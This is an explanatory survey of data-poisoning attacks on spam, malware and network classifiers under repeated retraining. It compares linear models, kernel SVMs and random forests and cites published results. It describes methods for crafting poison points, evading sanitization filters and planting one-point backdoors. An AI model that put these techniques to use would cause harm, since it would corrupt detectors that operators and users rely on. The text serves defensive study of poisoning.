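# Random forests, linear models and kernel models under incremental poisoning

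## What is incremental poisoning, and which classifiers are compared?

In incremental poisoning, an attacker corrupts a machine-learning classifier by adding or changing a small amount of its training data at each of many updates. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, using a rule fitted to past examples. Organisations use classifiers to filter spam, malware and network attacks, and refit them regularly because both normal traffic and attacks keep changing. Some of the new training data therefore comes from attackers.

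Random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees, often lose less accuracy to corrupted training data than linear models and kernel support vector machines do. This is evidence for using them in such a filter, but it comes mostly from comparisons that corrupt the data once and at random. An attacker who returns every week, perhaps knowing which model is in use, is harder to defend against.

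A company might retrain its spam filter every weekend on the past week's mail. A spammer cannot change the filter or the stored mail, but can send any number of messages, which become training data. This makes spam filters a classic target, as *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) points out. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe an attack on a real filter, SpamBayes, which scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends messages containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words, and the recipient correctly marks them as spam. The next training run raises the spam score of every word in the dictionary, and the filter starts to block legitimate mail. A user who keeps losing messages may well switch the filter off, which lets the spammer's advertising through.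 In their tests, on a training set of 10,000 messages, a small percentage of attack messages did heavy damage.

### The update loop

One cycle of retraining, or round, runs roughly as follows.

1. The current model classifies whatever arrives, some of it sent by attackers.
2. The operator stores the new data, sometimes after throwing out items that the current model flags as suspicious.
3. Users, outside tools or the current model itself attach labels.
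4. The operator fits a new model or adjusts the old one, and puts the result into service until the next round.

What an attacker can do depends largely on who supplies the labels. In a personal spam filter, the user does. Huang and colleagues thought it hard to trick people into marking spam as legitimate and easier to trick them into marking legitimate messages as spam, so they designed the dictionary attack to need only the label "spam". With web mail, however, they add that some users may be malicious and mislabel messages on purpose. For malware, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), says that attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms, while anti-virus signatures or other external methods provide the labels. Attackers can also plant files in honeypots, which are decoy systems that collect malware. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector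 Machines*, from 2012, states that an attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database but may be able to supply new entries for it.

Some detectors use no labels. Those that monitor industrial plants often retrain on the plant's own operating data to keep up with slow drift in the sensors. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during training so that the real attack later looks normal. According to Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, attackers have a reason to do this because it is difficult to do much physical damage to a process while evading a neural-network detector trained on clean data.

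The old model also affects the new model's training data. Huang and colleagues observe that the old model usually selects or labels some of that data, and that its mistakes change what users pay attention to. Users notice spam in their inbox and correct it, but they are less likely to check the spam folder for legitimate mail.

Operators also differ in how much past data they keep, which can change the effect of the same attack. Suppose a filter starts with 100,000 clean messages and receives 10,000 more each week, 100 of them written by the attacker. The poison budget, meaning the number or share of training points the attacker controls, is 1% per round. If the operator retrains on all accumulated data, the poisoned share after ten weeks is 1,000 out of 200,000, or 0.5%. If the operator retrains only on the latest week, the share is 1% every time, and last month's poison is no longer in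 the data (though it may still have influenced which data the operator kept). Keeping everything can protect a model considerably. For a simple anomaly detector that draws a sphere around the mean of its data, Huang and colleagues report that the number of points needed to shift the sphere grows exponentially with the distance if all past data stays in the mean. However, the detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the data.

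When a model is updated in place, each new example or small batch adjusts the existing model and can then be discarded, whereas both kinds of retraining refit the model from stored data. Logistic regression suits updating in place because each example requires only one small correction to its weights. An ordinary random forest does not, and streaming versions use trees that grow as examples arrive. *Online AutoML* (2026) tests five tree-based streaming classifiers, two single trees and three ensembles, alongside a drift detector, a test that monitors the stream for change and triggers an update or replacement of the model. One ensemble, the adaptive random forest, can replace individual trees when the data appears to have changed. It shares a name and a voting rule with the ordinary forest, but poison enters and leaves it differently, so a result for one does not necessarily apply to the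 other.

### The boiling frog attacks

The idea of poisoning slowly, to exploit the loop, goes back to work on network monitoring in 2008 and 2009. The target was a detector for traffic surges in a backbone network, such as those that denial-of-service attacks produce by flooding a victim. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data varies most. It treated traffic that varied along those directions as normal and raised an alarm when traffic had a large component outside them. An attacker who planned to flood one route could therefore send extra, variable traffic, called chaff, along it beforehand. The chaff tilted the "normal" directions towards that route, so the later flood stood out less.

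Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, measured the effect of poisoning on a PCA-based anomaly detector, using data from Abilene, a US research network. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. After a week of chaff (junk traffic added by the attacker) that raised traffic on the poisoned links by 10% on average, the detector missed 24%.

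The slow version is named after the folk tale about a frog in gradually heated water. In *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), the operator retrains the detector from scratch each week on the previous week's traffic, minus anything the old detector flagged. The attacker adds a little extra traffic, called chaff, and increases the amount each week. Most of it passes, the new detector treats it as normal, and so the next, larger dose passes too. To reach a 50% chance of evasion in a single week, the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18%. Growth of 5% a week achieved the same in three weeks. Three such increases compound to about 16%, so on these figures the slower attack ends at nearly the same level of traffic but with much smaller weekly jumps. At growth rates of 5% or less, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week, while at 15% it rejected noticeably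 more at first. A companion paper from the same year, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, describes the trade-off as much less chaff in exchange for a moderately longer attack. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) separately applied the metaphor to network coordinate systems, which estimate the delay between computers.

The multi-week test in *ANTIDOTE* used simulated traffic with no long-term drift, because the detector did not work consistently from week to week on the real six-month record. The experimenters reasoned that steady traffic is the easy case for a detector, so a failure there is informative, which seems fair. A more important limitation for choosing a classifier is that PCA is unsupervised and belongs to none of the model families compared here. The boiling-frog experiments show that retraining can amplify a weak attack,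 but they did not test whether a forest would have resisted longer. Experiments that follow supervised classifiers over many rounds are much rarer.

### What attackers want and what they can change

NIST maintains a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The latest final edition, from March 2025, distinguishes three goals for someone who poisons training data. A draft successor released on 9 November 2026 (NIST, 2026) concentrates on agentic systems (AI that carries out tasks with some independence) and still sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

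- **Availability poisoning** lowers accuracy across the board until the model is useless. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is an example.
- **Targeted poisoning** changes the prediction for a few chosen inputs, say one competitor's invoices, and leaves the rest alone. Attacks on a whole subpopulation, such as all mail from one region, lie somewhere between this and availability poisoning.
- **Backdoor poisoning** teaches the model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern is present. A spammer might get messages containing an odd phrase into the training set as legitimate mail, then put the phrase into later spam. The attacker has to control some inputs after training as well as before it.

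How easily a defender can detect poisoning depends on the attacker's goal. NIST notes that availability attacks usually show up in performance figures, but a backdoored model can still score well on clean test data. Most comparisons of forests with other models report overall accuracy, which on its own reveals little about targeted attacks or backdoors.

The simplest poisoning method is label flipping, which changes the labels of training points but not their features. It requires no knowledge of the model, though NIST warns that an attacker may need to poison a large share of the data to reduce overall accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the version common in experiments, which gives a randomly chosen wrong label to a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the training points. Because the changes are random, the experiment is closer to a test of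 careless labelling than of an intelligent attacker.

The alternative is to insert new points whose features the attacker designs. The attacker can then calculate which points would do the most harm to a particular model. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* does this with budgets of 5% to 20% of the training set, and lets the inserted points take values that no real email or patient could have. Its optimum is therefore an upper bound on the training loss a realistic attacker could cause. When attackers choose the features but not the label, as malware authors do when they submit files to a scanner, the attack is called clean-label poisoning. Attackers can also alter existing points by a limited amount, which is a case between flipping and inserting. Huang and colleagues modelled the chaff attacks this way because the attacker could add traffic to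 a time slot that other people were also using, but could not create a new slot.

### The models and their decision rules

The list x contains the numbers, or features, that describe an input. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail.

**Logistic regression** computes a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each feature and b is a constant. It converts the sum into a probability of spam, 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), and predicts spam when this exceeds one half, which is exactly when f(x) is positive. The decision boundary, where f(x) = 0, is a straight line if there are two features and a flat surface if there are more. Training sets w and b to minimise the sum of log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) over all training points, usually with a penalty on large weights. Every point contributes to that sum, though points far from the boundary on the correct side contribute very little.

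**The linear support vector machine**, or linear SVM, predicts by the same rule, the sign of w·x + b, but differs in training. Its loss for each point is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero when the point is on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin. Only the remaining points, called support vectors, determine the boundary, so removing any other point would not change the solution.

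**The kernel SVM** replaces the weighted sum of features with a weighted sum of similarities to training points: f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b. Only support vectors have a nonzero weight αᵢ. The similarity K is often the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), which is 1 when two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel the boundary can curve, and a large γ lets it bend around small groups of points because the similarity falls quickly. A large γ therefore raises the model's capacity, meaning how complicated a boundary it can fit.

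**A decision tree** sends the input through a series of tests on single features, such as whether the word "invoice" occurs more than twice, until it reaches a leaf. The prediction is the majority label among the training points in that leaf. The training algorithm works from the top down, at each step choosing the test that leaves the two resulting groups purest. A common measure of impurity, for a group in which a share p is spam, is 2p(1 − p), which is zero when all labels agree. With no depth limit, a tree can keep splitting until a leaf contains a single training point, which gives it very high capacity.

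**A random forest** trains many decision trees, each on a random resample of the data, and lets each split consider only a random subset of the features. The trees then decide by majority vote. The usual argument for forests in this setting is that if poison corrupts only a few trees, the others may outvote them. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares a 100-tree forest with logistic regression and a linear SVM. The forest comes from scikit-learn, which averages the class proportions in the leaves instead of counting votes, though this makes little difference when the trees are fully grown.

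### Two meanings of "margin"

Discussions of robustness often credit one model or another with a large margin, and the word has two senses that are easy to confuse.

The geometric margin is the distance from a data point to the decision boundary. For a linear model it equals y(w·x + b)/‖w‖, which is negative if the point is on the wrong side. If w = (3, 4) and b = −5, a spam message (y = 1) at x = (3, 4) has w·x + b = 20 and ‖w‖ = 5, so its geometric margin is 4. SVM training favours boundaries that leave a wide margin between the classes. A kernel SVM measures that margin in a transformed space, and a margin that is wide there need not be wide in the original features.

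An ensemble's vote margin is the gap between the votes for the winning class and the votes for the runner-up, as a share of all votes. If 80 of 100 trees classify a message as spam and 20 classify it as legitimate, the vote margin is 0.6, and an attacker must change at least 31 votes to reverse the decision.

Vote margin and distance from the decision boundary are not interchangeable. Suppose all 100 trees split on the same feature at a threshold of 0.50. They would all vote the same way on a message with the value 0.51, giving it the largest possible vote margin, even though it is only 0.01 from the boundary. If poisoned data moved every tree's threshold to 0.52, all 100 votes would change.

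## How can a few poisoned points move a linear model?

A linear model has one set of weights for all inputs. If a poisoned message raises a spam filter's weight on the word "invoice", every later message containing "invoice" gets a higher score, even if it otherwise looks nothing like the attacker's. Adding Δw to the weights changes the score of an input x by Δw·x, which is zero only when x is at right angles to Δw, and a change in the constant b shifts every score equally. An attacker can therefore change predictions on legitimate data by placing poisoned points in a region that contains none.

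### A one-dimensional example

The simplest linear classifier computes the mean of each class and assigns an input to the class with the nearer mean. Suppose there is one feature, with 100 negative training points averaging −1 and 100 positive ones averaging +1. The boundary lies halfway between the means, at 0.

An attacker adds five points labeled negative at x = 20. The negative mean becomes (−100 + 5 × 20)/105 = 0, and the boundary moves to 0.5. If the five points are at x = 3 instead, the negative mean becomes (−100 + 15)/105, or about −0.81, and the boundary moves only to about 0.095.

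Both cases use 5 poisoned points in a training set of 205. The effect differs by a factor of about five because each point shifts the mean in proportion to its distance from the mean. If the operator caps the feature at 3, the attacker needs 34 poisoned points to move the boundary to 0.5.

Capping feature values before training is therefore an easy defence for a linear model. For example, a spam filter might count at most three occurrences of any word. The cap has to come from trusted data or from knowledge of the feature. Dividing by the largest value in the training set does not help, because that value may come from the attacker's point.

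### The influence formula

Logistic regression and the linear SVM find their weights by minimising a loss, so there is no class mean to follow. A classic result from robust statistics still gives an estimate of what one point does. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into machine learning. If θ stands for the fitted weights and n for the number of training points, adding a point z changes the weights by about

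Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) gives the direction of weight change that raises the new point's loss fastest, and how steeply the loss rises. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights in the opposite direction. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how quickly the loss on the existing data grows as the weights leave their optimum. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. This resistance is weak in directions where the existing data varies little, so a poisoned point that pushes in such a direction moves the weights further.

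For logistic regression without an intercept, the gradient of the loss on one point is −σ(−y·f(x))·y·x, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The factor σ(−y·f(x)) lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 when the model confidently predicts the opposite of the label. The gradient is then almost as long as the feature vector x, so a mislabelled point with a long feature vector has a large gradient.

In a logistic regression model with a single weight of 1, a point labelled negative has a gradient of size 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 at x = 2 and almost exactly 20 at x = 20. If the point at x = 20 had a positive label, as the model predicts, its gradient would be smaller than one ten-millionth. Similarly, in a linear SVM, the gradient of a point's loss is −y·x if the point is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and zero otherwise.

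One reason keeping all past data can protect a model is that each point's influence is divided by n, so it shrinks as the training set grows.

Koh and Liang checked the formula on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They removed the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one test image, one at a time, and retrained a logistic regression each time. The predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss matched closely.

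The estimate is less reliable when a model has about as many parameters as training points, or more, as can easily happen in a text filter with one weight per word. Rubinstein and Hopkins report in *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) that in such cases the estimate tends to understate the effect of removing points, even for logistic regression. They also describe simple poisoning attacks that would fool a detector built on the standard formula.

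### One point with no limit on its features

A single poisoned point can be enough to move a linear model if nothing restricts the features, as Hoang (2024) argues in *The poison of dimensionality*. The attacker picks the weights that the model should learn. At those weights, the gradients of all the clean points add up to a vector g. The attacker then adds a point whose gradient is −g, so the total is zero. Because the loss is convex, a zero gradient means that the chosen weights minimise it.

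This works for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Hoang also states it for logistic regression, but there the chosen weights must be small enough. Once they classify the poisoned point correctly, that point can do little to keep them large against the pull of the clean data. The attacker can still force the weights to point in any direction. In a model without a constant term, the direction alone determines the predicted class, so the attacker controls the classes even though the predicted probabilities stay near one half.

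Hoang's attacker has to know the clean data. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, drop that requirement for a backdoor. Their attacker knows the size of the training set, the training method and its settings, a bound R on the length of clean feature vectors and a bound on the model's outputs. The attacker picks a random direction, which in a space with many features is likely to be nearly at right angles to every clean point, and adds one long point along it. For a linear SVM, the backdoor takes hold if the length r of that point satisfies

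r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

τ is the largest cosine between the poison's direction and any clean point, and C sets how heavily training penalizes errors relative to large weights. With n = 1,000, τ = 0.1, R = 1 and C = 1, the poisoned point has to be about 100 times as long as the longest clean one. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the poison vector to a later input.

A cap on feature values would stop a point of that length. An unused direction, such as a pixel that is blank in every clean image, is harder to protect. Clean data does not constrain the model's weight in that direction, so the required length falls to 1/√C, which is 1 in the example. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned model then makes the same predictions on clean data as an unpoisoned one. An operator can remove this vulnerability by dropping features that never vary in trusted data.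 Points much shorter than the general formula requires were enough in the experiments, but Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would detect them.

### Attacks that respect the limits

Limits on the features make poisoning harder but don't prevent it. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov attacked a linear SVM that distinguishes two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. The model was trained on 100 MNIST images of 784 pixels each. They started with an image of one digit labeled as the other, then changed its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the model's loss on separate validation images, recomputing the SVM after each step.

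In the runs shown, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The starting image, an ordinary mislabelled digit, did much less damage, so most of the effect came from designing the features. The finished images looked like blends of the two digits, with the bottom of a 7, for example, straightened to resemble a 1.

One poisoned image in a training set of 100 is about 1% of the data, and by the influence formula a single image among 10,000 would have roughly a hundredth of the effect. The attacker also knew the training data and chose the poisoned image's label. Biggio and his co-authors call this control over the label an important practical limitation, since in a spam filter the users decide the labels. With a linear kernel the error surface has no upper bound, so they had to limit the attack themselves by stopping the search once the point was too far from the training data.

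Larger attacks need more points, but most of them can be duplicates. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) proves that if any set of poisoned points can make a two-class SVM or logistic regression learn certain weights, copies of just two distinct points, one from each class, can do the same without using more points in total. This is possible because poison affects the fitted weights only through the sum of its gradients, and copies of two well-chosen points can produce the same sum. The proof assumes that the permitted region for each class is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members, and that the poison does not change the region.

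Copies also help the attacker get past filters. A common filter discards training points that are far from their nearest neighbours, and a point surrounded by its own copies passes easily. Koh and colleagues designed attacks to evade five types of filter, including this one. With 3% poison, they raised a linear SVM's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron email collection, a spam-filtering benchmark, and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. These figures are for a strong attacker who knew the training data, the test data and the training procedure, though the task is realistic.

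Poisoned points can also sit in the middle of the data. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) examines an attack that puts points near the mean of one class and labels them as the other class, so that no straight boundary can separate the training data. Every feature value is ordinary, so capping the values has no effect. But each point has less leverage. In the one-dimensional example, five negative points at x = +1 would move the boundary only to about 0.048.

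The poisoned points in this attack lie unusually close together. Gulciftci and Gursoy flagged points whose neighbours were too near, and found every poisoned point in two image datasets with no false alarms. Koh and colleagues clustered their points to evade the opposite rule, which flags points whose neighbours are too far away. An attacker who knew about Gulciftci and Gursoy's rule could spread the poisoned points out.

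Another defense is to cap the size of each point's gradient during training, which limits how much any one point can change the model. Hoang argues that this fails when a model has a very large number of parameters. The gradients of honest points then lie in nearly random directions and mostly cancel, while the attacker can align all the poisoned ones. With D parameters, each poisoned point can have as much influence as about √D honest ones.

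For linear regression, Hoang proves that an attacker can make any chosen weights a stopping point of training once the number of parameters, D, exceeds 169 times the square of the ratio of honest to poisoned points. With one poisoned point per 100 honest ones, that is about 1.7 million parameters. The proof assumes that the attacker can choose the features and that honest data is abundant and spread evenly in every direction. Real mail is not spread evenly, so the number is only a rough guide. Hoang concludes that label flipping is about √D times less harmful and should not be the standard test of poisoning. Comparisons that only flip labels may make linear models look safer than they are.

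### When linear models resist

Some linear models lose very little accuracy even under the strongest known attacks. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested four attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression. They added poisoned points equal in number to 3% of the clean training set and used no filtering. The damage varied widely between datasets, but the four attacks mostly did similar damage on any given dataset.

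Suya and colleagues attribute the variation to three properties of the data, all measured along the direction of the clean model's weights. Separation is the distance between the two class means, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and permitted range is the distance between the most extreme values a poisoned point may take. The table gives their results for the linear SVM. "Filtered Enron" is the Enron data without the 3% of points nearest the boundary.

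| Dataset | Error before attack (%) | Rise in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (income) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photos) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
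| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to robustness. The model for Filtered Enron made almost no errors before the attack and suffered the largest rise, while the Adult model was wrong on a fifth of its inputs and barely got worse. (For the two ratios, Suya and colleagues used only test points that the clean model classified correctly, which matters mainly for Adult.)

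When the classes are far apart and compact, most points have a large geometric margin, so a small shift of the boundary changes the predicted class of only a few. In the one-dimensional example, suppose both classes follow a normal distribution and the poison moves the boundary from 0 to 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the error rate rises from 2.3% to 8.0%. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it rises from almost zero to 0.3%. SVM training favors a boundary with a wide margin, but it uses the poisoned data and cannot create separation that the classes lack.

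The permitted range limits how far the poison can shift the boundary in the first place. Suya and colleagues prove that, under the best possible attack,

error ≤ L + ε·ℓ(S),

where L is the clean model's average loss on clean data, ε is the amount of poison relative to clean data, S is the permitted range and ℓ(S) is the loss on a point that lies a distance S on the wrong side. The proof compares two models. Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together, so the poisoned model's total cannot exceed the clean model's total on the same data. The clean model loses L on the clean part and at most ℓ(S) on each poisoned point. The error rate, in turn, cannot exceed the loss.

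For the SVM's hinge loss, ℓ(S) = 1 + S. With L = 0.02, ε = 3% and S = 2, the error cannot exceed 0.02 + 0.03 × 3 = 11%. With S = 40, the bound is 125%, which guarantees nothing. The bound shows when a linear model is safe but does not predict how badly an unprotected one will do.

Reducing the permitted range gives only limited protection if the classes overlap. On the Enron data, Suya and colleagues used two filters that discarded points too far from their class mean. The filters raised the ratio of separation to permitted range from 0.01 to 0.11, but the ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18. The attack still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filters.

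Suya and colleagues also trained linear models to tell trucks from ships, using neural-network features of increasing quality. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage, with a correlation of −0.98 between each ratio and the rise in error. They describe these findings as correlations, though their exact results for one-dimensional normal distributions show the same pattern. The findings suggest that features that clearly separate spam from legitimate mail could help protect a spam filter, as long as attackers cannot also poison the system that produces the features.

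A different training method may also help a linear model resist poisoning when the data has a large margin. Shen (2024) proves in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* that a linear classifier can tolerate a constant share of maliciously altered points if the data has such a margin and meets certain distributional conditions. The method weights each training point to limit the effect of corrupted points on the gradient. An ordinary SVM does not weight points this way, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

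### Flipping labels to change one prediction

An attacker can change the one prediction that matters, such as the decision on a particular loan application, while overall error stays low. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) measures how exposed a single prediction is to label flipping. The measure is the smallest number of training labels that must change for some linear classifier to fit all the changed labels and also give the attacker's chosen answer on the test point. In one case from a handwriting dataset, changing two labels out of more than a thousand was enough for a "0" to count as a "4".

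Finding the exact number of training points that must be poisoned to change a prediction is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. Gupta and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds instead. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the desired label, train a linear classifier and count the original training points it misclassifies. For the lower bound, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training points to nearly a third. The lower bounds were often close to zero, which leaves the true values quite uncertain.

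An attack can fail even when the upper bound is low, because training may settle on a different classifier from the one the attacker needs. Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels they had identified and retrained. On the five datasets with average upper bounds of about 4% or less, the test point received the desired class in only 17% to 55% of cases. On the eight datasets where the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, it changed between 13% and 32% of the labels on average. An attacker who can only flip labels therefore seems to need a much larger budget for a dependable result than one who can design the features.

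## Does a kernel make a support vector machine easier to poison?

A kernel can make a support vector machine (SVM) harder or easier to poison, depending on the kernel and its settings. The Gaussian kernel (also called the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel) removes the leverage that extreme feature values give an attacker against a linear model. But it also lets the boundary bend around small groups of points, and an attacker who picks those points well can do more damage than against a linear SVM.

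### Two limits on a single point

A kernel SVM scores an input x by

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b.

Training keeps every weight αᵢ between 0 and a constant C, which the operator chooses. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, explain how a point's position determines its weight. A point on the correct side and beyond the margin gets weight 0. A point exactly on the margin usually gets a weight in between, and a point inside the margin or on the wrong side gets C.

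A mislabelled message deep inside the other class therefore gets the maximum weight, C, however badly the model fits it. A poisoned point that resembles the class whose label it carries may get weight 0 and have no effect. Biggio and colleagues warn that this can halt their attack, which adjusts a poisoned point step by step.

With the Gaussian kernel, K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), distance also limits how much one point can directly add to any score. The similarity never exceeds 1, so the point adds at most C, and it adds less the further away it is. With γ = 0.5, the similarity is 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.01 at distance 3.

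Other kernels, such as the linear kernel xᵢ·x, grow with the inputs instead of falling off. A polynomial kernel such as (1 + xᵢ·x)³ grows much faster than the linear one. The table shows K with one feature, for a legitimate input at x = 1 and a poisoned point at two positions.

| Poisoned point | Linear kernel | Cubic kernel | Gaussian kernel, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 3 | 64 | 0.14 |
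| x = 20 | 20 | 9,261 | practically 0 |

At equal weight, moving the poisoned point from 3 to 20 multiplies its direct effect by about 7 with the linear kernel and by about 145 with the cubic kernel. A polynomial SVM can therefore be more exposed to extreme values than a linear SVM. Capping the features helps too, because a polynomial kernel is bounded when its inputs are bounded.

Even with the Gaussian fall-off, a poisoned point can affect scores far from it. Training requires Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0, so the positive and negative points must have the same total weight. When a poisoned point enters with weight C, other weights have to change to restore the balance. The constant b may change too, which would shift every score.

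### What the theory guarantees

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, bound the whole effect of one point, including these readjustments. They study models that minimise the average training loss plus λ‖f‖², where ‖f‖ measures how complicated the function is and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Such a penalty is called regularisation. Uniform stability is the largest change in the loss on any possible input when one training point disappears. For an SVM without the constant b, trained on m points, they prove that it is at most

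κ² / (2λm),

where κ² is the largest value of K(x, x). Since C equals 1/(2λm), the bound is simply Cκ². For the Gaussian kernel κ² is 1, and the proof shows that removing or adding one point cannot change any score by more than C. The same argument for a linear SVM gives C times the length of the poisoned feature vector times the length of the input. A poisoned point of length 20 could therefore shift the score of an input of length 1 by up to 20C.

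Suppose an attacker adds 20 points to the training set of a Gaussian SVM. With C = 0.01, the scores can change by at most 0.2 in total, so every input that the clean model scores above 0.2 or below −0.2 keeps its class. With C = 1 the bound is 20. As the margin lies at scores of 1 and −1, that guarantees very little. (A small C also compresses the clean scores. Cutting C by a factor of 100 lowers the ceiling on all scores by a factor of 10, so the real gain is smaller than it looks.)

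When an operator retrains on a growing dataset, the bound for each point shrinks in proportion to 1/m if λ is fixed, but does not change if C is fixed instead.

Robust statistics offers a related result. Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, give conditions under which the influence of any single point on a kernel classifier has an upper limit. Christmann and Van Messem (2008), in *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression*, restate them: the kernel must be bounded and continuous, and the loss must be smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives. (They write the Gaussian kernel with γ as a width, so a large γ in their paper corresponds to a small one here.)

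This is because a kernel model replaces the point's feature vector in the influence formula with one of length √K(x, x), which is always 1 for the Gaussian kernel. With the logistic loss, the gradient can then never be longer than 1.

The SVM's hinge loss has a corner, so it does not meet the smoothness condition. Hable and Christmann (2009), in *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*, cover it with a different definition of robustness. They prove that, with a bounded continuous kernel and a fixed penalty λ, small errors in many training points or large errors in a few have only a slight effect on the distribution of fitted models, whatever the sample size. The guarantee fails if λ shrinks to zero as the data grows, but every proof they knew of that SVMs eventually reach the best possible accuracy relies on shrinking λ that way. An operator who does so to learn finer detail as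 data accumulates gives up the guarantee.

These results are good evidence that the Gaussian kernel helps against a few outliers, but much weaker evidence that it helps against an attacker who controls 5% or 10% of the training data. An upper limit on influence may still be large, and the influence function describes the effect of only a vanishingly small amount of contamination. In practice, Biggio and colleagues found that SVMs with both linear and nonlinear kernels were vulnerable to poisoning, assuming the attacker knew the training data.

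### How capacity helps the attacker

γ controls how far each point's effect reaches, and with it the model's capacity. Suppose an attacker gets a spam message into the training set labelled as legitimate. It has weight 1, and five correctly labelled spam messages, each with weight 0.3, lie at distance 1 from it. Hold these weights fixed and ignore b and all other points. The score at the poisoned message is then 5 × 0.3 × exp(−γ) − 1.

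With γ = 0.1, the score is +0.36. The neighbours outweigh the poisoned point, and the model still classifies messages of this kind as spam. With γ = 2, the neighbours are too dissimilar to count for much, so the score is −0.80 and the model lets such messages through. At distance 3 from the poisoned point, the poison has more effect with the smaller γ. It lowers the score by 0.41 when γ = 0.1 and by almost nothing when γ = 2.

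A large γ keeps the damage local but makes it easy to cause. With a small γ, each poisoned point affects a wider area, but many more clean points counteract it. Which setting is worse depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who needs one type of message to get through would prefer a large γ, while one trying to ruin overall accuracy has to create many local errors or find a group of points that shifts the boundary where the data is dense.

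### Linear and Gaussian SVMs under label flipping

In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tested the second kind of attacker, who knows the training data and the learning method, may flip a fixed number of labels, and wants to maximise the error. Finding the most damaging set of flips is NP-hard, so they designed four heuristics. One chooses flips to rotate the boundary as far as possible, and another builds up groups of flips that do more damage together. Because these are heuristics, the worst case may be worse than what they measured.

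The first experiments used two artificial datasets with two features, one that a straight line can separate and one that needs a parabola. Each had 200 training points and 800 test points, and the attacker flipped 20 labels in a single batch. The support vector machines used C = 1 with both kernels and γ = 0.5 with the Gaussian kernel. The table gives the test error in percent.

| Labels flipped | Straight-line data, linear kernel | Straight-line data, Gaussian kernel | Parabola data, linear kernel | Parabola data, Gaussian kernel |
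|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 2.3 | 25.5 | 2.5 |
| Random (worst of 10 draws) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 25.8 | 5.9 |
| Farthest from the boundary | 4.9 | 2.4 | 26.8 | 2.9 |
| Nearest to the boundary | 4.1 | 6.3 | 25.0 | 6.0 |
| Strongest of the four heuristics | 10.0 | 16.4 | 27.5 | 21.8 |

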